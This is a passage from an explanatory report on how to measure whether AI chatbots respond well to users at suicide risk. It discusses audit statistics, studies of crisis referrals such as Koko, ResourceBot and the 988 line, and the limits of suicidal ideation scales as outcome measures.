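The 0.015% figure is the least useful because ordinary conversations dilute it. If Ash's users had held another 20,000 conversations about cooking, the rate would have halved without anyone in distress getting a better reply. If 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of risk, a bad reply to every one of them would still give a failure rate of only 0.05% of all messages.

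The 3.75% figure errs in the other direction, since it covers only conversations that the classifier had already missed. The best of the four figures is 0.56%, but calculating it meant assuming that all 456 conversations flagged by both the judge and the classifier were true cases, which no psychologist checked. If only half were, the rate would be about 1%.

Stamatis and colleagues also report that no conversation involving suicide risk went without crisis resources, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So after no failures in n cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three.

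Here n must be the number of conversations involving suicide risk, not all 20,000. It is at most 536, a count that also includes self-injury, so the true failure rate could be 0.56% or more. If a service had a million such conversations a week and failed in 5,600 of them, an audit of this size would still have a 5% chance of finding no failures.

For the same reason, the fall from three failures in September to none in December is weak evidence of improvement. September had 345 probable cases, so its failure rate was 0.87%. At that rate, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing no failures in December's 191 probable cases.

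### The conversations nobody read

No psychologist read any of the 19,200 conversations the judge did not flag, so the true failure rate could be much higher. If 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged conversations involved a real risk, and Ash offered none of those users crisis resources, there would be 19 more failures and the rate would rise from 0.56% to 4.0%.

A second automated detector helps only if it catches cases the first misses. A judge and a classifier may both overlook the same slang, languages or indirect hints. One Ash user devised a private code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier missed it, although Ash recognised the meaning and gave crisis resources. A psychologist who saw only the later conversation might have missed it too.

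Reviewers can estimate how many crisis conversations were missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged ones and weighting each by the number it represents. If they read 1 in 50, each case they find counts as 50. They can save effort by reading a larger share of the conversations that came close to being flagged, as long as they give those a correspondingly smaller weight.

Take the earlier example of a million messages with 500 true cases, of which the classifier catches 450. Suppose that 40 of the 50 missed cases fall just below the classifier's threshold and the other 10 are scattered among everything else. A typical review might look like this:

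| Messages | Total | Read | Weight | Cases found | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,450 | 1,450 | 1 | 450 | 450 |
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| All others | 988,550 | 19,771 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 490, close to the true 500, and reviewers read about 2% of the messages. They no longer need to assume a specificity because they counted the false alarms directly.

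The same weights apply to failures. Suppose that 9 of the 450 flagged cases received a bad reply, as did 2 of the 4 cases found just below the threshold. The failure rate among flagged cases alone is 2.0%. If each case below the threshold counts as 10, the total is 29 failures in 490 cases, or 5.9%. Failures are likely to be more common among unflagged messages because these trigger no banner or alert, so leaving them out makes a service look safer than it is.

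Random sampling still gives imprecise estimates when misses are very rare. In the last row of the table, reviewers would find a missed case in about one sample in five, and finding one would raise the estimate from 490 to 540. If they found none, there could still be up to 150 missed cases by the rule of three. A service can narrow that range by having a language model screen a much larger random sample, but people must still check some of the messages the model doesn't flag.

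Outsiders without access to the logs can instead create test conversations whose content they know. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account. None of these conversations triggered an alert to the parent. If more than about 22% of such conversations triggered alerts, seeing no alerts would be unlikely even with only 12 accounts.

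OpenAI disputed the test on the grounds that alerts can take hours to start working after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have ended before then, according to a Reuters report relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the test, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert. If OpenAI is right about most of the accounts, the test measured the delay in setting up alerts and is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT detects risk. Repeating it on accounts linked several days earlier would help separate setup delays from failures to detect risk.

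### When the classifier changes

Improving a classifier can make users' behaviour appear to change. Suppose its sensitivity rises from 90% to 95% and its specificity from 99.9% to 99.95%. If a million messages still contain 500 true cases, the number of flags falls from 1,450 to 975, and crisis messages seem to have dropped by a third.

The failure rate also changes. If 10% of true cases receive a bad reply and no false alarms do, the share of flagged messages with a bad reply rises from 3.1% under the old classifier to 4.9% under the new one, so the chatbot appears to have got worse even though its replies are the same.

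In the Ash audit, the judge flagged 5.8% of conversations in September and 2.2% in December, but the researchers had also raised the number of verdicts needed to flag a conversation from one of four to three of four, so these figures don't show whether fewer users were at risk. The stricter rule also removed the more doubtful conversations from the psychologists' review, and failures may be easiest to miss in those conversations.

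Companies also use different definitions. Anthropic's classifier deliberately flags fiction about suicide, so a count of its flags would not be comparable to OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of planning or intent.

A service can keep its figures comparable when its classifier changes by running the old and new versions on the same conversations for a while, and by having clinicians review random samples using the same definitions each time. However, the chatbot's replies also influence what users write. A chatbot that asks directly about suicide will draw out more explicit answers, so the number of detected cases can rise because the crisis response has improved. The number can also fall because the chatbot's replies have discouraged people in danger from talking about it.

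## Whether people use the help they are pointed to

A service's logs can show that a chatbot recommended a crisis line, but usually not what the user did after leaving the conversation. To find that out, researchers need the user's own account, a count of clicks or calls, or the crisis line's records. None of the 53 people surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues reported contacting a helpline, but the survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether a better referral would have changed that. The most useful evidence comes from an experiment on an app older than ChatGPT.

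### The Koko trial

Koko was an anonymous app where users posted about stressful situations and helped one another see them differently. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019), Jaroszewski, Morris (a co-founder of Koko) and Nock tested whether a short automated exchange could persuade users in crisis to contact the services the app listed.

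The trial began with 39,450 people who signed up in August and September 2017. Software randomly assigned each person to a treatment or control group when they opened an account. Classifiers then scanned their posts, and human moderators checked the doubtful ones. This process identified 1,580 users as possibly at risk of serious, imminent harm, 775 in the treatment group and 805 in the control group. About two thirds of the 1,580 confirmed that they were in crisis, and just over half of those named suicidal ideation as their main concern. Others named self-injury, eating disorders or abuse.

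Both groups saw a list of crisis services. The control group then carried on using Koko as usual, while the treatment group rated how likely they were to try the services. Anyone who chose "very likely" received nothing more. The rest saw a menu of five common worries and could read a short response to each. Someone who feared a call would bring the police, for instance, read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

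Five hours later, Koko asked users whether they had tried any of the services. Only 652 people (41.3%) replied. Among them, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said yes, making the treatment group 1.23 times as likely to report using a crisis service (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.46).

It is unclear which part of the treatment made the difference. Only treatment users had to say how likely they were to seek help, and that question alone may have prompted some of them to act. Within the treatment group, neither the kind of worry users read about nor the number of worries predicted whether they used a service. Users' stated intentions also did not match their later reports well. The published percentages imply that about 110 of the 159 treatment users who said they had tried a service had earlier said they were not likely to.

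### What the missing answers could hide

More than half of the people in the trial, 928 of 1,580, never answered the follow-up question. Jaroszewski and colleagues also calculated the result with all of them counted as non-users:

| | Treatment group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Users in crisis | 775 | 805 |
| Answered the follow-up question | 325 | 327 |
| Said they had used a crisis service | 159 | 130 |
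| As a share of those who answered | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| As a share of everyone in crisis | 20.5% | 16.1% |

The paper reports the ratio between the last two percentages as 1.20, but dividing them gives 1.27. The gap is 4.4 percentage points, or one extra person using a crisis service for every 23 who received the treatment.

This is an intention-to-treat analysis, but it assumes that all 928 missing answers were "no". Someone who used a crisis line and then ignored Koko's message would count as a non-user. The result could disappear if nonrespondents in the two groups used services at different rates. If 30% of nonrespondents in the treatment group and 37% in the control group had used a service, the overall rate would be 38% in both groups.

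The researchers got almost the same result when they estimated the missing answers from what they knew about each user. However, Koko collected no ages, genders or locations, so they had little information to base the estimates on. The two groups replied at similar rates, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have replied in each.

Self-report is a further weakness. Koko had urged the treatment group to "be honest" about their plans and then tried to change their minds, so they had more reason to give a pleasing answer later. If 30 of the 325 treatment users who replied had falsely said yes, that would account for the whole effect. More than 40% of the people who reported using a service were recorded as using an "unknown" one. Among users who had told Koko they were not in crisis, 40.7% of those who replied said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues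 infer that some of these users had denied a real crisis. Some people may instead have tapped "yes" without much thought, or counted opening a web page as trying a service.

The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that a brief exchange can change what people say they did, but weaker evidence that it leads more of them to reach a counsellor. Researchers could settle the second point by counting actual contacts.

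### Two later tests

Many social media platforms automatically show a hotline number to anyone who searches for or posts about suicide. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised test of a one-minute intervention for young people on social media. The treatment group was also offered mini-courses lasting five to eight minutes, like those described in *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias). Someone who completes a course may well benefit without contacting anybody, so a rise in the use of "resources" need not mean a rise in calls.

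ResourceBot, which adapted Koko's approach for people who repeatedly report suicidal thoughts, had a much less encouraging result. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith (2024) recruited 74 American adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week and sent them six short surveys a day for two weeks. When someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10, ResourceBot could appear, at most once a day. It offered crisis services, asked what might stop the person from using them, and responded to the answer.

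ResourceBot appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened and submitted it 192 times. An hour after each submission, a follow-up survey asked whether they had used a crisis service. Nobody said yes in the 165 completed surveys. In separate daily surveys, three people reported using some kind of crisis resource, but only one had called a crisis line. Another had attended group therapy, and the third could not remember what they had used.

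These 165 answers came from no more than 35 people, so by the rule of three the true share of users who would contact a crisis service could still be as high as about 9%. That is far below the 48.9% reported in the Koko trial. ResourceBot's shorter follow-up may explain part of the gap, since Koko's users typically replied about 11 hours after seeing the list. The participants also differed, as Koko's users had just posted about a problem hoping for a response, while ResourceBot's had agreed to answer surveys for money. The ResourceBot study also had no control group, so it cannot show whether the tool affected how likely people were to seek help.

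### Clicks and calls from search engines

Search engines have shown crisis line numbers for longer than chatbots have, and their records don't rely on people remembering what they did. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes an advertisement for the US national crisis line that appeared next to searches related to suicide. Google showed it 16,505 times over 16 days in 2019. People clicked on it 664 times (4.0%), and these clicks led to 101 calls (0.6% of the times it was shown).

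Calls from the advertisement cost only $13.57 each, but nobody knows how many would have been made without it. Google often displays its own crisis line banner above such advertisements, and some callers would have used that instead. Onie and colleagues argue that when the banner was absent, the advertisement led people to seek help who otherwise would not have, but those people could also have found the number further down the page. A fair test would show the advertisement to a random half of searchers and compare the number of calls from each half.

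In a second campaign, in Australia, 22.8% of clicks led to a "conversion", compared with 15.2% in the first. But a conversion could now mean downloading a file or spending more than two minutes on the website, so the higher figure does not show that more people sought help.

*Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) examined what people searched for after seeing a crisis line box. On Bing, 38.6% of those who clicked on the box later searched about suicide again, compared with 40.1% of those who did not click, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study also compared Bing with Google in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. At the time, Google showed the box in all four places, but Bing did not show it in Hong Kong or Taiwan. In those two places, later searches did not differ significantly between the search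 engine with the box and the one without it.

Cheng and Yom-Tov conclude that the boxes do no harm and that any benefit to search behaviour is small. In Hong Kong, 35.7% of Google users later searched for suicide methods, compared with 26.1% of Bing users. The comparison was so imprecise that even this gap could have been due to chance, so it does not support much of a conclusion. The study also did not measure calls, so someone who dialled the number could look the same in the data as someone who ignored it.

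A chatbot service that wants to know whether its referrals work faces the same problem at several points:

| What the service counts | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A click | The user noticed the link and opened it | Whether they tried to reach anyone |
| A call | The user tried to reach someone | Whether anyone answered, and whether they would have called anyway |
| A completed conversation | The user talked to a counsellor | Whether they were safer afterwards |
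| Continuing care | The user got help beyond the crisis | Whether it prevented an attempt |

The first gap appeared among ResourceBot's participants, who could open a list of crisis services in the study's app at any time. They selected a service from it 199 times, but the daily surveys recorded only one call. Participants skipped about a third of those surveys, so they may have made others, but counting all 199 selections as help-seeking would still have greatly overestimated how often they sought help.

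### Why people turn help down

Psychologists use the term "help negation" for the tendency of people in distress to refuse or avoid help. One explanation is that suicidal thoughts and the emotions that accompany them make it harder to solve problems, so avoiding everyone can seem like the best option. If this is right, the people who most need a referral may be the least likely to follow it.

The evidence for that pattern is mixed. In the Australian campaign, people who searched for phrases expressing suicidal thoughts or intent clicked on the advertisement 3.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for people searching for help, which is consistent with help negation. But in the Koko trial, high-risk users were no less likely than others to say they would use a crisis service. Among ResourceBot's participants, 27 of 48 said they were not likely to use one when intent was high and 21 of 48 when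 it was low, a difference too small to mean much.

Among the Koko users who were reluctant to use a crisis service, 53.1% said this was because they just wanted to chat, 42.5% because they did not want the police called, and 30.7% because they felt their thoughts were too intense. Jaroszewski and colleagues also cite research by Gould and colleagues in which 40% of crisis line callers with suicidal thoughts named fear of being sent to hospital as a barrier.

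ResourceBot's participants were more sceptical about the services themselves. In 46% of the completed follow-up surveys, they said they had not thought a crisis service would help, and in 42%, that they had handled things on their own. At the start of the study, 25 of the 74 participants had already called a crisis line, and they rated its helpfulness at an average of 1.1 out of 5.

These reasons call for different responses. A few sentences can correct an exaggerated fear of the police, but they are unlikely to persuade somebody who has called before and found it useless. Describing that person's refusal as help negation would ignore their experience. Koko's designers left out one common reason, that the user was not in danger and could cope alone, because they could not know whether it was mistaken. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested almost never asked about barriers, so the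 Koko result is weak evidence of what their repeated referrals achieve.

### Chatbots alongside other help

Someone who just wants to chat can now do so with a chatbot, which could be a first step towards talking to other people or a substitute for it.

Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would turn if they had suicidal thoughts. They were less likely to choose a chatbot than friends and family or professionals. Their willingness to use a chatbot was unrelated to their overall willingness to turn to friends and family or to professionals, but those more willing to use a chatbot were also more willing to use anonymous online sources. When the researchers adjusted for people's general readiness to seek help, those more inclined to use a chatbot were less inclined to turn to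 friends and more inclined to turn to a partner.

This could mean that chatbots draw people away from their friends, or that people who already find it hard to confide in friends turn to chatbots. The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it cannot distinguish the two. It also measured intentions, which predicted reported behaviour poorly in the Koko trial. With only 58 people, it could easily have missed a modest relationship.

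Some people may be replacing continuing professional care with AI tools. In a survey by Ueda (2026), 145 of 511 people who had ever seen a mental health professional (28.4%) felt they had gone less often since they started using AI tools for the same purpose. Some would have cut back anyway, because they had recovered or could no longer afford it, and the survey has no comparison group to show how many.

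Getting someone into care is difficult even without a chatbot. Nepal and colleagues note that patients treated in an emergency department for a suicidal crisis often miss the follow-up care they are referred to. They also cite a review in which programmes to promote help-seeking improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour. A user who tells a chatbot that they feel more open to therapy may therefore still not go.

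### Whether crisis lines reduce harm

If a referral leads someone to call a crisis line, the line's aims include reducing their distress and risk of suicide, and sometimes connecting them to further care (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020, *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*).

A scoping review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts*, covers nine studies of telephone crisis lines, including three of the US national line. All nine found less suicidal distress after the call. Several compared ratings from before and after the call, without a comparison group of similar people who did not call.

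That design tends to overstate how much a crisis line helps. People call when they feel especially bad, and many would feel somewhat better later even if nobody answered. If callers rate their distress at 8 out of 10 at the start and 5 at the end, but it would have fallen to 7 in the same time without the call, then the call accounts for two of the three points. Callers who hang up early may also give no second rating, which leaves some of the least satisfied callers out of the results.

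Still, distress is less likely to fall sharply on its own during a single phone call than over several weeks, so these studies are fairly good evidence of short-term relief, but much weaker evidence that fewer callers later attempt suicide.

These results and the low ratings from ResourceBot's participants could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because neither group represents everyone who calls a crisis line. Coppersmith recruited only people who had recently had suicidal thoughts, which excludes anyone whom a crisis line had helped to recover fully. Studies that rate callers at the end of a conversation have the opposite bias, since they measure any relief before it has had time to fade.

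### Suicide deaths after the launch of 988

In July 2022, the United States introduced 988 as a shorter number for its existing national crisis line. In an April 2026 research letter in *JAMA*, Patel and colleagues used earlier trends to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide without the launch. They then compared this projection with the actual number, as Scientific American explains. By the end of 2024, there had been 35,529 deaths against 39,901 expected, according to AJMC (2026), a difference of 4,372, or 11.0%. PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (2026) gives the age range as 15 to 23, which appears to be a mistake.

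This is more relevant than a rating of distress because it counts deaths, but the estimate depends on the projection. If suicide among young people was going to fall anyway, perhaps because the worst effects of the pandemic were passing, the estimate of 988's effect would include that fall too. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Launch of 988 hotline linked with drop in suicide deaths among teens* (2026) notes that the researchers cannot say 988 was the only cause.

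Differences between states offer a partial check. Suicide deaths were 18.2% lower than expected in the states where answered calls increased most, by 146%, and 10.6% lower in the states with the lowest uptake. This is what we would expect if 988 saved lives, but the size of the reduction in low-uptake states suggests that other causes may also have contributed. If other causes explained all of that 10.6% and affected every state equally, 988 would account for only about 7.6 of the 18.2 percentage points in the high-uptake states. It would account for more if 988 had also reduced deaths in the low-uptake states, and for less if the high-uptake states had also expanded other mental health services.

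A planned study should make a better comparison. Only some states fund 988 through a charge on phone bills, and *Design considerations for developing measures of policy implementation in quantitative evaluations* describes a plan to compare changes in outcomes between states that introduce the charge and states that do not, a method called difference-in-differences. The outcomes include suicide deaths, self-reported attempts and emergency department visits for self-harm, so the study may also show whether better-funded crisis lines prevent nonfatal injuries.

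## What suicidal ideation scales can and cannot show

Suicide deaths and hospital-treated attempts are rare and slow to appear in records, so researchers often ask people about suicidal thoughts instead. The answers arrive within days, and many more people report suicidal thoughts than attempts. But the results depend heavily on the wording and timing of the question.

### What the instruments ask

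The C-SSRS consists of four scales, which *Instruments to assess suicide risk*, a systematic review, describes. The first rates the severity of suicidal thoughts in five steps. The second rates their intensity: how often they come, how long they last, whether the person can control them, what deters the person, and why the person has them. The third covers behaviour, including preparations and attempts that the person or somebody else stopped. The fourth rates the physical damage from any attempt.

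Other instruments are simpler:

| Instrument | What it asks about | Period | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SSRS severity scale | The most serious of five kinds of suicidal thought | Depends on the version | 1 to 5 |
| Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation | 19 scored items, including the wish to live, the wish to die and planning | Past week | 0 to 38 |
| Item 9 of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire | Thoughts of being "better off dead or of hurting yourself in some way" | Past two weeks | 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day") |
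| Smartphone surveys | Often the desire or intent to kill oneself "right now" | The present moment | Often 0 to 10 |

A two-point fall means different things on the C-SSRS and the Beck scale. A fall from 5 to 3 on the C-SSRS means the person no longer reports any intention to act, while a two-point fall on the Beck scale could come from one-point drops on almost any two items.

Item 9 is the crudest of the four because someone who self-harms with no wish to die could give the same answer as someone planning suicide. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of 23 smartphone survey studies, similarly criticizes single questions because they may not separate passive suicidal thoughts from active ones or from intent.

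The cut-off also affects how often a tool appears. In a pilot of ResourceBot with eight people, Coppersmith set the tool to appear when someone rated their intent above 3 out of 10. It appeared twice in 369 surveys, both times to the same person, so he lowered the cut-off to anything above 1 for the main study.

Classification errors tend to make real differences between groups look smaller. Suppose that 50% of users in one group and 40% in another have active suicidal thoughts. If a question correctly identifies 60% of true cases and wrongly counts 10% of everyone else, the measured rates would be 35% and 30%. The measured difference would be 5 percentage points, half the true difference.

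### How well ideation predicts suicide

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies of nearly 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide. The odds of suicide (the number who died by suicide divided by the number who did not) were 3.41 times as high among people who had expressed suicidal ideation as among those who had not. Sensitivity was 41%, meaning that 41% of people who died by suicide had expressed suicidal ideation. Specificity was 86%, meaning that 86% of people who did not die by suicide had not expressed it.

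The studies' results varied widely. The researchers estimated that the odds ratio in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 28.1, so 3.41 is a poor estimate for any particular group.

In groups recruited outside psychiatric care, sensitivity was only 22%, specificity was 96% and the positive predictive value was 0.3%. Suppose that 5 out of 10,000 such people later die by suicide:

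| | Died by suicide | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had expressed ideation | 1 | 400 | 401 |
| Had not | 4 | 9,595 | 9,599 |
| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

One of the 401 people who had expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide, as did four people who had expressed none. Those four may have developed suicidal thoughts later rather than hidden them, since most studies asked about ideation once and then followed people for years. People who tell a chatbot that they want to die may also differ from people answering a doctor's question, so 0.3% is only a rough guide to their risk.

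Item 9 has been easier to test because clinics use it so often. Simon and colleagues (2016), in *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death*, followed 509,945 American outpatients who had completed the questionnaire. The two-year risks they estimated translate into these numbers:

| For every 10,000 people answering | Suicide attempts within two years | Suicide deaths within two years |
|---|---|---|
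| "Not at all" | 50 | 4 |
| "Nearly every day" | 350 | 19 |

Answers to item 9 clearly separate groups with different risks, but an answer of "not at all" does not rule out danger. Among patients who attempted suicide within 30 days of completing the questionnaire, 39% had answered "not at all", as had 36% of those who died by suicide in that period. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* reports that 67.9% of adolescents who attempted suicide within a year had not given a positive answer to the item.

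*Prediction of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts* (Daray, Grendas and colleagues, 2025) is the best summary of evidence on the C-SSRS. In it, each extra point of severity multiplied the odds of a later non-fatal attempt by 1.46. If each point has the same effect, someone who has a plan and intends to carry it out has about 4.5 times the odds of someone who only wishes to be dead. Evidence on deaths is much more limited, coming from only two studies.

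Comparing severity and intensity point by point is misleading because the intensity score covers many more points. Daray and colleagues call severity a stronger predictor than intensity, which multiplied the odds by only 1.11 per point. But the intensity score is the sum of five items, each on a five-point scale, so it can rise by 20 points, which would multiply the odds by about eight.

### Predicting risk and registering change

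These figures show who is more likely to attempt suicide, but a trial of a crisis response needs a score that changes when the response changes how people feel.

In the same meta-analysis, people with a past suicide attempt had 2.78 times the odds of a later attempt. A past attempt would therefore be useful for choosing whom to study, but it can't serve as an outcome because no treatment can remove it from someone's history. A version of the C-SSRS that asks about the worst suicidal thoughts in a person's lifetime has the same drawback, since that score can never fall.

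Scores on item 9 of the PHQ-9 can change, but only slowly, because the item covers the past two weeks. If someone has had suicidal thoughts every day for two weeks, talks to a chatbot on Monday night and has none on Tuesday, their truthful answer on Tuesday evening is still "nearly every day". A study that used item 9 the next day would miss the improvement.

By contrast, a question about suicidal thoughts "right now" can register relief within the hour, but one rating may be little help in predicting next month's thoughts. In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues estimated that a rating of suicidal intent helps to predict later intent for only two to three hours. The estimate for the desire to die was about 20 hours.

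Repeated ratings may predict suicide attempts better than a single rating. *Multidimensional variability in ecological assessments predicts two clusters of suicidal patients* cites a study in which 83 hospital patients rated their suicidal thoughts several times a day, and the ratings predicted suicide attempts after discharge very accurately. Because the study had so few patients, the method could be much less accurate in a new group.

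A scale also cannot show improvement in someone who already scores zero. All 105 participants in the study by Coppersmith and colleagues had recently had suicidal thoughts, but for 74% of them the most common rating of intent was zero. An average over all their ratings could therefore hide a large benefit during the few dangerous hours. Even a real fall in ideation may not lead to fewer suicide attempts.

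### Thoughts that change within hours

Those participants answered 20,255 surveys over six weeks. Some surveys came hours apart, while others came every ten minutes for an hour. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average.

The spacing of the surveys strongly affected the results. Using the widely spaced surveys alone, the researchers estimated that severe desire to die lasted 9.5 hours at a time, but with the ten-minute surveys the estimate fell to 1.4 hours. Of the 31 people who ever reported high intent, six did so only in the ten-minute surveys.

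Other studies also find rapid change. *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* cites research on 54 people who had recently attempted suicide. About a third of their ratings differed from the previous one by at least one standard deviation, a large shift over a few hours. But people also return to their usual levels. In a study cited by *Do Feelings of Defeat and Entrapment Change over Time?*, changes within the same person accounted for 25% of the variation in passive ideation and 36% in active ideation, and lasting differences between people accounted for the rest.

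A trial can miss a benefit if it measures suicidal ideation at the wrong time. Suppose a new crisis response shortens a typical episode from three hours to one. A survey two hours after the conversation would show a difference between the groups, but a survey the next morning would probably show none, even though people who received the new response spent two fewer hours in danger.

Asking more often would help, but people tire of answering. *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect*, a six-month study of outpatients in Madrid, limited this burden by asking two to four questions a day from a pool of 34. If each question was equally likely to come up, each appeared about once every 11 days, far too rarely to catch an episode lasting a few hours.

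### What people leave out

About half of people with suicidal thoughts deny them when a health professional or researcher asks, according to psychologist Joseph Obegi's analysis of 22 studies, reported in Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021). About half of those who died by suicide had denied such thoughts in the week or month before their death. Obegi says patients fear being shamed, accused of seeking attention or sent to hospital.

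In one study, nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them on the phone less than 24 hours later. Some were probably hiding them, but these thoughts can pass within hours, so others may have answered truthfully both times.

*Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023) combined 94 studies and found that only 45.9% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told anyone. *Non-disclosing youth* surveyed 513 young Australians who had experienced suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional, and found that 39% had never told that professional about the thoughts.

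If people conceal suicidal thoughts equally often in both groups of a trial, the difference between the groups will look smaller than it is. A bigger problem arises when the crisis response itself affects how honest people are. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 users in each group have suicidal thoughts a week later. In the group with the old response, 80% of those 500 admit it. The new response can alert a parent, so only 60% admit it in the other group. Since 400 people report suicidal thoughts in the first group and 300 in the second, the new response appears to have cut ideation by a quarter, even though it is equally common in both groups.

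A response could also appear to increase suicidal thoughts when it has only made people feel safe enough to report them honestly.

Coppersmith notes in the ResourceBot paper that participants may play down their suicidal thoughts or stop replying if they expect their answers to prompt a call from the study team. He cites a study that tested for this effect and found mixed results.

### Scores that fall on their own

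People who confide in a chatbot or call a crisis line at a bad moment would often feel better later even without help. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

A person's suicidal intent might be 8 out of 10 on one day in ten and 2 on the other days. If a study enrols them on a bad day, when they tell a chatbot about their thoughts, their expected score on a randomly chosen later day is 2.6, a fall of 5.4 points without any help. Data from Coppersmith and colleagues fit this pattern. They estimated with a model that ratings above a person's usual level tend to drift back towards it, and that intent does so faster than desire.

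A comparison group shows how much of the fall would have happened anyway. In this invented trial, software randomly assigns users to a new crisis response or a plain banner:

| Group | Average intent at disclosure | Average intent a day later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New crisis response | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Plain banner | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

A company that published only the first row could truthfully say that suicidal intent fell by 43% within a day, even though the second row shows that the new response did no better than the banner.

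The banner and the new response may both still reduce intent. If intent had fallen only to 5.0 in a third group given no crisis response, each response would account for one point of the three-point drop in its group.

Random assignment makes this comparison fair because both groups enter the study at equally bad moments. Comparing users who disclosed suicidal thoughts with users who did not would be unfair because only the first group starts with unusually high scores.

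### Whether asking changes the answer or the risk

There is evidence that clinicians' questions do not plant the idea of suicide, and Daray and colleagues cite studies that found no such harm from screening in the general population either. In one of them, high-risk students who answered questions about suicide reported less distress and fewer suicidal thoughts than high-risk students who were not asked.

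If being asked about suicidal thoughts gives people some of the benefit of a good crisis response, a trial that surveys both groups will underestimate how much the response helps ordinary users, who receive no survey. The comparison between the groups remains fair because both receive the questions. Researchers can check for this underestimate by surveying only a random part of each group and following everyone through medical records.

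Asking people questions often could also change how they answer. Coppersmith and colleagues found little sign of this when they compared the ten-minute surveys with the widely spaced ones. People's average ratings were very similar in both, and those with high averages in one had high averages in the other. This suggests that asking several times in an hour does little to change the answers, but every participant answered surveys for weeks, so the study cannot show how they would have felt without the surveys.

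### When the chatbot collects the answers

A chatbot could ask the C-SSRS questions during a crisis, at almost no cost. People might also answer more honestly. The 2023 review of disclosure found that people disclosed more in writing online than in speech, and in Obegi's analysis, many app users later denied on the phone things they had told the app.

The system being tested would also be measuring its own success. ResourceBot had a similar weakness because it responded to high ratings in the same app that collected them. Anyone who found the tool annoying could avoid it by rating their intent at 1 or below. The consent form said that the study team was not monitoring answers in real time, which removed the fear of an unwanted call, but participants could still give low ratings to avoid the tool.

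A chatbot can influence the answers in more ways than a fixed survey can. It may phrase the question differently after a warm conversation than after a tense one, and users may not want to disappoint it. It also records answers only from users who stay. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 users stay until the end and have an average intent score of 3, while the other 600 leave early and have an average of 6. The chatbot would record an average of 3, although the true average is 4.8. A new version that drove away more distressed users could lower the recorded average further.

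A language model can also estimate severity from what users write. This requires no extra questions and covers everyone who keeps talking, but, like a count of crisis conversations in the logs, it depends on how the chatbot's replies affect what people say. Suppose 1,000 users express suicidal intent to each of two versions of a chatbot. With the first version, 800 keep talking about it. The second version only repeats a crisis line number, and 400 keep talking about it. The model would find half as many users with intent after the second version's replies, even if both groups felt equally bad.

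A fairer test would have an independent team, rather than the chatbot, take the final measurement. The team could send every user in both groups the same questions at the same times, without knowing which version each person had used. It would also need to try to reach those who had left the conversation early. The service could still use severity estimates from chat text if the team checked them against these answers separately for each version, because a model may be accurate for one version's conversations but not another's. Laws that mention measuring suicidal ideation will do little to show whether a crisis response works if they let the chatbot measure its own results.

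## When a substitute outcome can stand for suicide attempts and deaths

When deaths would take too long to count, researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, an outcome that stands in for the one that matters, and assume that an effect on the surrogate shows an effect on the real outcome. For example, doctors judge many heart drugs by blood pressure because it responds within weeks, while strokes take years to accumulate. Suicide researchers have long used suicidal ideation in the same way, although the Institute of Medicine noted in *Reducing Suicide* (2002) that it was unclear whether ideation strongly predicts suicide.

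### A good predictor that misled doctors

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely than other heart attack patients to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, reasonably assuming that this would prevent deaths.

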